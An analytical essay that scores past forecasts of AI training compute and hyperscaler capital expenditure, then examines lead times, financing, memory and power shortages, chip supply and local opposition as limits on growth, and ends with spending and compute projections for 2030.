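The worst forecast extended a trend with no slowing. In 2018 Brockman told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the rapid growth in training compute to continue for another five years. A doubling every 3.4 months would have taken the largest run from AlphaGo Zero's level to about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, the largest model then, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 8,000 times less.

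Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called that forecast bold and calculated how long the trend would remain affordable. The cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years. The US government could afford the trend for another year or so. Allowing for much cheaper specialized hardware, Carey estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

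Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended years before cost became a barrier, when the largest training runs still cost only millions of dollars. A budget limit gives the latest date by which growth must slow. Forecasters who expect growth to continue until that date will predict the slowdown too late if something else slows growth first.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with the same trend line. By their calculation, a single training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken. The trend had already broken by then, as GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing that the line implied for its release date.

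Before GPT-4 came out, Lohn and Musser also estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 used about half as much compute, and OpenAI put the cost at around $100 million. Being within a factor of two is very good for a model that nobody outside OpenAI had seen, although Lohn and Musser assumed it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which it almost certainly did not.

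Their view of the obstacles has held up less well. They thought the main barrier to larger models was arguably the difficulty of passing data between thousands of processors without congestion. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of the time, trained on 4,480 chips. Developers now build data centers with hundreds of times as many H100-equivalents. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing after the break, but they gave no rate, so that part of their forecast can't be scored.

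Later in 2022, Epoch AI published a forecast with an explicit slowdown. Epoch assumed that training compute would keep doubling every six months before returning to a doubling time of about 20 months, close to the pace before deep learning. It gave 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years.

The median projection for the largest training run in 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about six times the median and 3.6 times the top of the range. However, the table behind the projection gives only the year, and the comparison depends heavily on the month. In January 2025, the largest known model was still Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the median projection was too high for that month by a factor of about 1.6.

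The assumed slowdown explains little of the error. In Epoch AI's formula, the growth rate falls gradually from the fast trend to the slow one over eight years, so it had barely fallen by 2025. Without any slowdown, the median forecast would have been only about 1.4 times as high. The main test of the assumption will come around 2030, the most likely end of the fast trend in the forecast.

People who forecast the cost of training directly did worse. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) how much the most expensive training run would cost. The median superforecaster expected tens of millions of dollars by the end of 2024 and around $100 million by 2030. The cost of training GPT-4 had already reached the 2030 figure in early 2023, and Grok 4 cost about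 five times as much to train in 2025.

Such errors have continued in other areas of AI. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

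### How well did people forecast capital expenditure?

Financial analysts expected spending growth to slow in both 2024 and 2025, but it sped up both times. According to Goldman Sachs, the consensus at the start of each year implied growth of about 20%, and actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. In late 2025, analysts expected year-over-year growth to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026.

Estimates for 2026 then rose quickly. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that by early that year the consensus had reached $667 billion, up $127 billion since the start of the earnings season. It had therefore been about $540 billion only weeks earlier, roughly 30% more than in 2025.

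TrendForce raised its forecast of cloud service providers' 2026 capital spending four times in a year. Its October 2025 forecast was $520 billion, which implied growth of about 24% (*CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026*, 2025). The expected growth rate rose to 40% by November (*CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026*, 2025), then to 61% in February 2026, 79% in May and 106% in October.

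In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, Epoch AI instead assumed that spending growth would not slow. Spending had grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, and extending that rate gave $770 billion for 2026, more than companies or analysts were projecting. Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

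The table compares these forecasts with what happened. The outcomes come from Vanguard's totals, except for TrendForce's forecast, which is compared with TrendForce's own later estimate.

| Forecast | Expected growth | Actual growth | Error in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, for 2024 | about 20% | 56% | 23% too low |
| Analysts, for 2025 | about 20% | 73% | 30% too low |
| Analysts, for 2026 | about 30% | 87% | 30% too low |
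| TrendForce, for 2026 | about 24% | 106% | 40% too low |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | about 70% | 87% | 9% too low |

Even the forecast that assumed no slowing was too low. It was much closer than the others, but Epoch AI made it in early 2026 and so had a few months' more information than TrendForce.

A fairer test is to apply one simple rule every year, such as assuming that growth will equal the previous year's. Because spending had just fallen, that rule would have missed 2024 by 38%, a larger error than the analysts made. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would have been only 9% and 8% too low, much closer than the analysts' forecasts. Extending a trend works while a boom continues, but it doesn't predict when one will start or, presumably, when one will end. In 2023, someone extending the previous three years' growth of about 17% a year would have forecast $245 billion for 2026, less than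 a third of the actual total.

Longer-range forecasts underestimated spending by more. Dell'Oro, a research firm that tracks data center spending by all kinds of companies, expected that spending to reach $1 trillion in 2029, but a year later it moved the date up to 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). Spending had grown 57% in 2025, the fastest rate since Dell'Oro began tracking it in 2014. Analysts' estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending has risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*.

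These misses all come from the same boom, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Analysts also base their estimates partly on what companies have already announced, and companies tend to spend more than they announce. The misses are a good reason to raise a consensus forecast for next year, but they are much weaker evidence about 2030, when the boom may have ended.

Analysts again expect spending growth to slow. Vanguard's consensus figures put hyperscaler capital expenditure at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1 to $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. Growth would fall from 87% in 2026 to around 40% in 2027, and then to almost zero.

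## What could make compute growth slow as it gets larger?

Analysts expect hyperscaler spending to level off after 2027, but size slows growth only if it creates some difficulty, such as longer construction times or too few willing lenders. A few of these difficulties increase with the absolute size of the build-out. Most depend on how close the build-out is to a limit, and several of those limits are changing.

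### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI made the most explicit argument that size itself slows the growth of AI compute. It reasoned that because nobody knows how well a much larger investment will pay, investors should prefer to scale up in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. The lead time, from deciding on an investment to having it in use, also gets longer with each stage.

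| What a lab has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

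From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

Longer lead times for larger orders don't necessarily make growth keep slowing. At 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Suppose OpenAI keeps increasing its orders at that pace without waiting for results, and an order ten times as large takes a year longer to arrive. Tenfold increases then arrive 3.9 years apart. Growth is slower, about 1.8 times a year, but it stays at that rate at any size.

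Growth slows with size only if the delays accumulate, as they would if investors waited out the full lead time of each stage before starting the next. The first tenfold increase would then take one extra year, the second two extra years and the third three. Compute would grow 1.8 times a year in the first stage, 1.6 times in the second and 1.5 times in the third. From the first stage to the second, the log growth rate would fall from 0.59 to 0.47 while size increased tenfold. In the size rule, g = a − b ln S, b would therefore be about 0.05 (0.12 divided by ln 10), more than three times the value from the Credit Suisse table of company sales.

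Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases. Starting in mid-2025, steady growth of 2.2 times a year reaches $1 trillion in late 2030. Adding a fixed extra year per tenfold increase moves that to the second half of 2032, and accumulating delays move it to mid-2033, which is closer to Epoch AI's date but still more than a year earlier. The 2.2-fold trend already reflects the two or three years that projects of OpenAI's size took in 2025, so adding the whole lead time at the $1 trillion scale, roughly five years, to the 2030 date to get 2035 would count that wait twice.

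The estimate of one extra year per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Epoch AI uses a year in its main calculation but says that lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months". At four months, the delays would push the trillion-dollar cluster back by less than a year even if they accumulate. Epoch AI also acknowledges that investors may learn to predict returns without waiting for deployment, and that builders can work faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

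Data centers have since grown much larger without taking longer to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page (updated November 2026). That is within the range the 2025 table gives for a $3 billion site. But GlobeSt (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take anywhere from just over a year to about 3.6 years. In 2025 Epoch AI used Meta's Hyperion, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a long lead time. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

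These build times differ somewhat from the lead times in the argument. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun on the land, which excludes the time spent finding a site, a power connection and a lender. For unfinished sites, the end date is a projection.

Companies also build in parallel, so ten one-gigawatt sites take no longer than one if there are enough crews, transformers and chips. A lab has to wait for a new chip factory only when demand exceeds what existing factories can produce. The longest lead time in the table therefore depends on how close demand is to that limit, even though the table lists it by dollar amount.

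Spending growth has so far sped up, although it was forecast to slow. OpenAI's plans for 2026 implied roughly threefold growth in compute spending, when Epoch AI had expected growth to fall below 2.2-fold, and hyperscalers' spending sped up as well. This is evidence against the idea that investors wait for each stage to pay off. It is weaker evidence about the four-to-five-year step, because most of the industry's chips still come from factories that were already built or under construction. *Global server demand is set to stay strong through 2027* (Tu, 2026) reports that tight supply is already lengthening lead times for servers.

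### Cash flow, debt and world output

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with the cash from their businesses. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so if the trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. On the same trends, Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

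If both trends continued for four years after the crossing, capital expenditure would be about 3.7 times operating cash flow, and the companies would have to fund almost three quarters of it from other sources. Some of them already need outside money. Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was negative $7.6 billion over the 12 months to June 2026, according to CFO Dive. Meta's fell 91% in the second quarter from a year earlier, to $784 million.

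Borrowing has risen with spending: hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six of the largest hyperscalers, a group that includes SpaceX. The agency doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that growth in capital expenditure will moderate from 2028 as revenue picks up.

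According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), past investment booms ended when companies no longer expected the next project to earn more than its financing costs, and this one may end the same way. The total already spent matters only indirectly, for example if additional data centers serve less valuable customers or lenders demand higher interest from a company that has already borrowed a lot.

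By one measure, this boom is already more extreme than the dot-com boom. S&P Global compares companies' capital expenditure with depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their existing assets, and finds a higher ratio than at the peak of any earlier cycle. But companies started this boom with much more cash relative to their spending. In 2021, firms in the S&P 500 stock index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital expenditure, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. That ratio has since fallen, partly because companies used cash to pay for data centers. S&P Global thinks the main risk is that companies switch from cash to debt before the returns arrive.

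World output sets a more distant limit. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. At 70% annual growth, it would reach 5% in about three years and exceed today's entire world output within nine. Growth has to slow before then, but it could slow much earlier, as it did around 2018.

Lenders have been more willing to finance AI compute than many people expected. Anthropic announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the program, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

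In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy racks of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can claim the racks as collateral, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of the deal lacks this protection and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%. Google provides similar support for another $15.2 billion of loans for five data centers.

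Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but the evidence for this is weaker beyond the next year or two. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. If every gigawatt needed about as large a guarantee as the first, Broadcom would be guaranteeing around $600 billion. A collapse in demand for AI that stopped Anthropic from paying would also hurt Broadcom's own sales, so the guarantee would be least reliable when lenders had to call on it.

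The Information takes the opposite view and describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, doubling AI's power capacity means asking lenders for much more money today than it did in 2023. But what investors consider affordable has also changed. When OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. By August 2026, the consensus tracked by S&P Global was that five companies alone would spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030.

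### Shortages that raise prices

If suppliers can't keep up with demand, part of the extra spending goes to higher prices, and compute grows more slowly. Suppose spending grows 60% in a year. Buyers get 2.4 times as much new computing power as the year before if price-performance still improves 1.49-fold, but only 1.6 times as much if expensive parts keep it from improving.

Memory is the clearest case. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise roughly another 270% in 2026. It forecasts that memory and storage chips will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

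The estimate that memory's share of spending will rise from 47% to 68% in 2027 is hard to believe in full. TrendForce expected total spending to grow 50% that year, so spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%. Yet TrendForce also expects shipments of AI servers to rise almost 36%. Even so, the figures clearly indicate that spending on memory will grow faster than its supply. Spending would more than double, while TrendForce expects the supply of server memory, measured in bits, to grow only 27%.

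Higher prices also explain why TrendForce raised its forecast of spending growth in 2027 from nearly 50% to 60%. EconoTimes attributes the increase to costlier servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers. None of these means that companies will install more computing power than TrendForce had expected, so the revision is not evidence of faster compute growth.

TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow more than 90% in 2027, which would mean about 40% more revenue per server than in 2026. Part of that increase comes from better chips and part from higher prices. In the wider server market, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecasts that revenue will rise 54% in 2026 but shipments only about 12%. IDC also attributes most of the revenue growth to richer configurations and higher component costs.

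Shortages depend on whether demand grows faster than suppliers can expand. A small industry can grow faster than its suppliers by taking capacity from other buyers, but AI has already taken much of the memory supply. TrendForce estimates that servers and AI chips will take 51% of the world's DRAM in 2026. Even if phones and personal computers got none, the amount available for servers would only double. After that, it could grow no faster than the memory industry does.

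Power is similarly scarce, so a site with a large grid connection and permits is worth far more than an empty field. Better chips ease the shortage somewhat by providing more computing per watt. The record for computing capacity at a single data center grows about 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the record for power doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year.

High prices eventually ease a shortage. TrendForce expects new memory factories to increase output in the second half of 2027, and some recent supply contracts include price ceilings. Chip designers can also use less memory in each system. When memory prices fall, compute will grow faster than spending for a while, so spending data will understate compute growth.

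### How long can a training run be?

Since 2020 frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI. They can't keep lengthening for long, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older technology. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time on its chips, but starting later lets it use better chips and algorithms. If these improve together at a log rate of r a year, a run of T years produces an effective amount of compute proportional to

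T × e^(−rT)

The best length for a training run is 1/r, where r is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, which makes r about 1.40 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Its central estimate is that training runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

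Once training runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold if the number and speed of chips kept growing at the same pace. This drop would happen only once and wouldn't depend on how much compute was already in use, because the formula for the best run length depends on the pace of progress rather than size. If AI helped researchers improve algorithms sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best run would last less than six months, which would reduce the compute in each run.

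Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips in each run. They could build clusters faster or spread a run across several sites. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run, which weakens one reason to wait.

### The labs' share of the world's chips

A training run can't use more chips than the world has. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power that chip makers sell has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continue and the world's stock of chips grows as fast as sales, the largest run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year.

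That share is still small. At a third of their peak 16-bit speed, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. On the fivefold trend, the largest training run would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP by then, or 0.6% of that. If the share doubled every year, it would reach about 10% after four years and pass 100% in the eighth.

A single developer would run out of chips much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and OpenAI needs many of them to serve customers and run experiments. A nine-month training run that used 10% of the world's AI computing for a year would occupy about 13% of the world's AI chips while it lasted, or nearly all of OpenAI's 2025 share. Growth in training compute therefore has to slow toward the growth rate of the chip supply within about four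 years, unless the leading labs obtain a larger share of the chips.

The largest AI developers still have room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. The five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. A lab can also grow by renting existing chips from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

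Epoch AI illustrates how long the two labs might keep growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute. If they start with 20% of that stock and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. The world's stock has more recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the two labs would have every AI chip in the world in less than four years.

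This is the clearest case of saturation, because growth depends on the fraction of chips that the labs already have. Once that fraction stops rising, a lab can quadruple its compute only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even after accounting for falling computing prices. With spending starting at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. But it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, since the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if yearly spending were flat.

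### What remains when spending stops growing

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, works out how sharp the drop could be. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The system planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and perform about 160 times as many operations per second, an increase of 3.55 times a year. Nesov estimates that the largest system's cost was rising 2.35 times a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which is probably out of reach unless AI has become far more useful.

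Once the budget stops growing, compute can grow only through better price-performance, which Nesov estimates improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful. Another increase of that size from price-performance alone would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Readers replied with several reasons to expect a milder slowdown. One pointed out that price-performance depends on the profits of chip designers, especially NVIDIA. If customers stopped increasing their spending, competition could force prices down. Nesov answered that even if such profits made up 60% of a system's cost, eliminating them would be a one-time gain that shortened the 22 years by less than three.

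Another reader counted chips instead of dollars, and estimated that computing per unit of chip area was growing 1.35-fold a year, production of AI chips 1.65-fold and the largest run's share of those chips 1.5-fold. Together, these give growth of about 3.3-fold a year. AI was using only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so it could still take over capacity from other products. Once it had done so, its share could no longer rise, but production might still grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold. The computing power of training systems would then grow almost 1.6-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

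According to a third, less reassuring reply, the supply of chip factories would become a constraint around 2028 even if funding continued. Price-performance might also improve more slowly when budgets stop growing, since chip companies fund research from their sales. The history of transistors suggests that this slowdown would be gradual.

Nesov's dates may be too early, because budgets have grown faster than the argument assumed. According to TrendForce, Microsoft alone planned to spend $190 billion in 2026, more than Nesov's training system for 2028 would cost. But Microsoft spreads that money over many sites and customers, and a single $770 billion system would still require about as much as all the hyperscalers spent in 2026. Whenever budgets stop growing, training compute will lose most of its growth at once, because spending provides about three quarters of it. Consensus forecasts charted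 by Vanguard show hyperscalers' budgets going flat from 2027.

### Local opposition

Local opposition could also slow data center construction. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, which would restrict construction in various ways. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

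Stargate, the infrastructure project of OpenAI and its partners, had met this kind of resistance before. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of its sites, banned future data centers, and residents opposed another site in Michigan. Epoch AI calls political opposition a real factor in whether the project finishes on time.

Public opposition probably comes closest to a true size effect. Ten data centers in a state bother more voters than one does, and people are more likely to notice a gigawatt site than a warehouse with a few thousand servers. As the total grows, each new site may become harder to approve, even if there is plenty of land and electricity left.

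But when a town votes no, the data center usually gets built elsewhere. Developers can look for another county, state or country, though this causes some delay and may mean a worse power connection. Local votes would hold down the total number of data centers only if they spread to most of the suitable places or led to statewide or national limits. Their effect will also be slow to appear, because data centers take around two years to build and most of the sites that will open in 2027 were already under construction when people voted.

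### Forces that could speed growth up

Size can also help. More compute allows labs to train better models and serve more customers, which brings in revenue that pays for more compute. Suppose revenue is proportional to C^α, where C is a lab's compute, and the lab spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips at a fixed price. Ignoring the retirement of old chips, its compute then grows at the rate

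g = k × C^(α−1)

If α is 1, doubling compute doubles revenue and the growth rate stays constant. If α is above 1, growth speeds up as the lab gets larger, like population growth in Kremer's model. If α is below 1, growth slows, much as it does under the size rule.

The available data suggest that α is close to 1. Over 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 14-fold. That implies an α of roughly 0.94, though the estimate is crude because it compares one company's computing capacity with two companies' revenue. Better algorithms also contributed to revenue, so the effect of compute alone is probably smaller. Combined revenue probably grew faster than compute in the first eight months of 2026, but OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn.

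Investors can strengthen this feedback by paying for chips before the revenue exists. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, to over $47 billion. Epoch AI argues that such growth makes lenders more willing to finance larger deals. If revenue disappoints, the same feedback slows compute growth.

AI could also make the build-out itself faster. Epoch AI mentions that robots might speed up construction and that AI systems might improve project design, though it calls both ideas very speculative. If automation saved a year for every tenfold increase in compute, it would cancel the extra year that Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase to add to lead times, and OpenAI's compute would keep growing 2.2-fold a year. If it saved more, growth would speed up as compute increased.

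Some economic models produce much stronger feedback. In one called GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, because the returns to automation are so high. Epoch AI considers that result dubious, and the model largely leaves out the time it takes to build factories and power plants.

Construction times also limit how quickly revenue can increase the supply of compute. Demand from AI labs grew so quickly in early 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. Labs with more revenue could outbid other users for existing chips, but a new chip factory would still take several years to build.

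## How much would a size discount change forecasts for 2030?

Using statistics on company growth would lower a forecast of AI spending in 2030 by 3% to 27%, depending on how the forecaster interprets them. Other assumptions matter more. For example, if spending levels off after 2027, as financial analysts expect, the 2030 figure falls by about three quarters.

All the projections below start from the same forecast. TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If their spending kept growing by 60% a year, in 2030 it would reach

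$957 billion × 1.6⁴ = $6.3 trillion

### Two readings of the firm data

In the Credit Suisse table of company sales, median growth falls from 11.2% a year in the smallest class to 2.0% in the class above $25 billion. Companies in the top class are roughly 300 times as large as those in the smallest, or about 2.5 tenfold increases.

A forecaster can describe that decline as a loss of 9.2 percentage points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase in size. They can also describe it as a fall by a factor of 5.6, which means that the growth rate halves with each tenfold increase. Both descriptions fit the two classes equally well, but they give different results for things that grow much faster than the companies in the table, such as AI spending.

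Subtracting 4 percentage points from annual growth for each tenfold increase in spending hardly changes the forecast. Spending in 2027 is 1.6 times its 2026 level, which is a fifth of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so growth drops from 60% to 59.2%. It drops to 58.4% and then 57.6% over the next two years, and spending reaches $6.1 trillion in 2030.

Halving has a larger effect. The log growth rate for 60% is 0.47, so the rule is

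g = 0.47 × 0.5^(log₁₀ S)

where S is spending as a multiple of its 2026 level. At S = 1.6, g is 0.41, which means growth of 50%. Growth then slows to 43% and 38%, and spending reaches $4.6 trillion in 2030. If the two classes are really two tenfold increases apart, the result is $4.3 trillion, and if they are three apart, it is $4.8 trillion.

Other evidence gives similar results if we assume that growth rates fall by a fixed percentage with each tenfold increase in size. Pig iron's log growth rate fell by about 45% per tenfold increase in output, which would put AI spending in 2030 at $4.7 trillion. Solar power's fell by about a third, which would give $5.1 trillion. The narrower spread of growth rates among larger firms implies a fall of 37%, which would give $5.0 trillion.

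These discounts are modest because spending would grow less than tenfold before 2030, even at 60% a year. At its current pace, training compute would grow 625-fold in four years, or almost three tenfold increases. Applying the halving rule directly to training compute instead of spending would reduce that growth to about 50-fold. But the firm data are evidence only about the part of that growth that comes from spending.

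### A ceiling tied to world output

A forecaster can also assume spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches some share of the world economy. An older Epoch AI forecasting tool took a related approach, using projections of world output to model investment in large training runs.

We assume that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year, including inflation, to reach $146 trillion in 2030. A cap of 3% of world output would limit spending that year to $4.4 trillion, and a cap of 2% would limit it to $2.9 trillion. A cap of 5% would have no effect by 2030, because spending under constant growth would reach only 4.3% of world output.

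Nobody knows what share of world output the cap should be. Investment in energy, including oil wells, power plants and grids, is roughly 3% of world output, so a 3% cap would let nine companies spend about as much as the world now invests in energy. That would be extraordinary but not impossible if AI produces enough revenue.

### The 2030 comparison

The table adds a projection based on analysts' consensus forecasts, which Vanguard charts for a smaller group of companies. Analysts expect those companies to spend $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.2 trillion in 2030. Scaling these figures up to cover TrendForce's nine companies gives about $1.5 trillion in 2030.

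| Rule | Capex in 2030 | Compared with constant growth | World chip stock in 2030, as a multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 60% | $6.3 trillion | | 34× |
| Growth falls 4 points per tenfold increase | $6.1 trillion | −3% | 34× |
| Log growth falls 37% per tenfold increase | $5.0 trillion | −20% | 29× |
| Log growth halves per tenfold increase | $4.6 trillion | −27% | 27× |
| Cap at 3% of world output | $4.4 trillion | −30% | 28× |
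| Cap at 2% of world output | $2.9 trillion | −53% | 21× |
| Analysts' consensus, scaled up | $1.5 trillion | −76% | 12× |

The forecast for 2030 depends far more on whether the boom continues after 2027 than on how strongly size slows it. The analysts' forecast also starts from lower growth, about 42% in 2027, but most of the difference comes from the three flat years that follow.

The starting growth rate matters about as much as the strongest size discount. TrendForce's August forecast of nearly 50% growth would have brought 2027 spending to about $1.3 trillion, according to DRAMeXchange. Continuing at 50% a year gives $4.8 trillion in 2030, almost the same as starting at 60% and applying the halving rule. Starting at 70% gives $8.0 trillion. TrendForce changed its forecast by ten percentage points within two months, so the starting rate is too uncertain for a small size discount to be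 worth much effort.

### From dollars to computing power

We convert spending into computing power by multiplying it by price-performance, which Epoch AI finds has improved 1.49-fold a year. The method works reasonably well for 2025. TrendForce put that year's spending growth at 65%, which implies that buyers got about 2.5 times as much new computing power as in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 times.

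Over four years, price-performance would improve 4.9-fold. Purchases of new computing power in 2030 would then be 32 times those of 2026 under constant growth and 24 times under the halving rule. Even under the analysts' forecast, where spending rises only about 50%, purchases would be almost eight times those of 2026.

The stock of chips varies less than yearly purchases do, because it includes everything bought in earlier years. The last column of the table assumes that companies own chips equal to about 52 million H100s at the end of 2026, including 32 million bought that year, and retire none before 2030. The halving rule lowers spending in 2030 by 27% but the stock by only 20%. The 3% cap leaves a slightly larger stock than the halving rule, despite lower spending in 2030, because the cap has no effect until that year.

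The rate of price-performance improvement is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the longer-run rate at only about 30% a year. At that rate, constant spending growth would increase yearly purchases of computing power 19-fold instead of 32-fold, a bigger reduction than any of the size discounts causes. Memory prices could slow the improvement for a while. TrendForce thinks the contract price of the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips could rise another 70 to 140% in 2027, giving chip suppliers such as NVIDIA more reason to raise their prices.

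As long as software improvements keep making models more efficient to run, users would feel only part of any slowdown in spending. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How much of a slowdown would reach training compute?

The cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year, while hyperscalers' total spending has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year. On a log scale, growth in total spending accounts for only about 40% of the growth in training costs. The rest came from developers putting a larger share of the world's chips into their biggest training runs and using those chips for longer.

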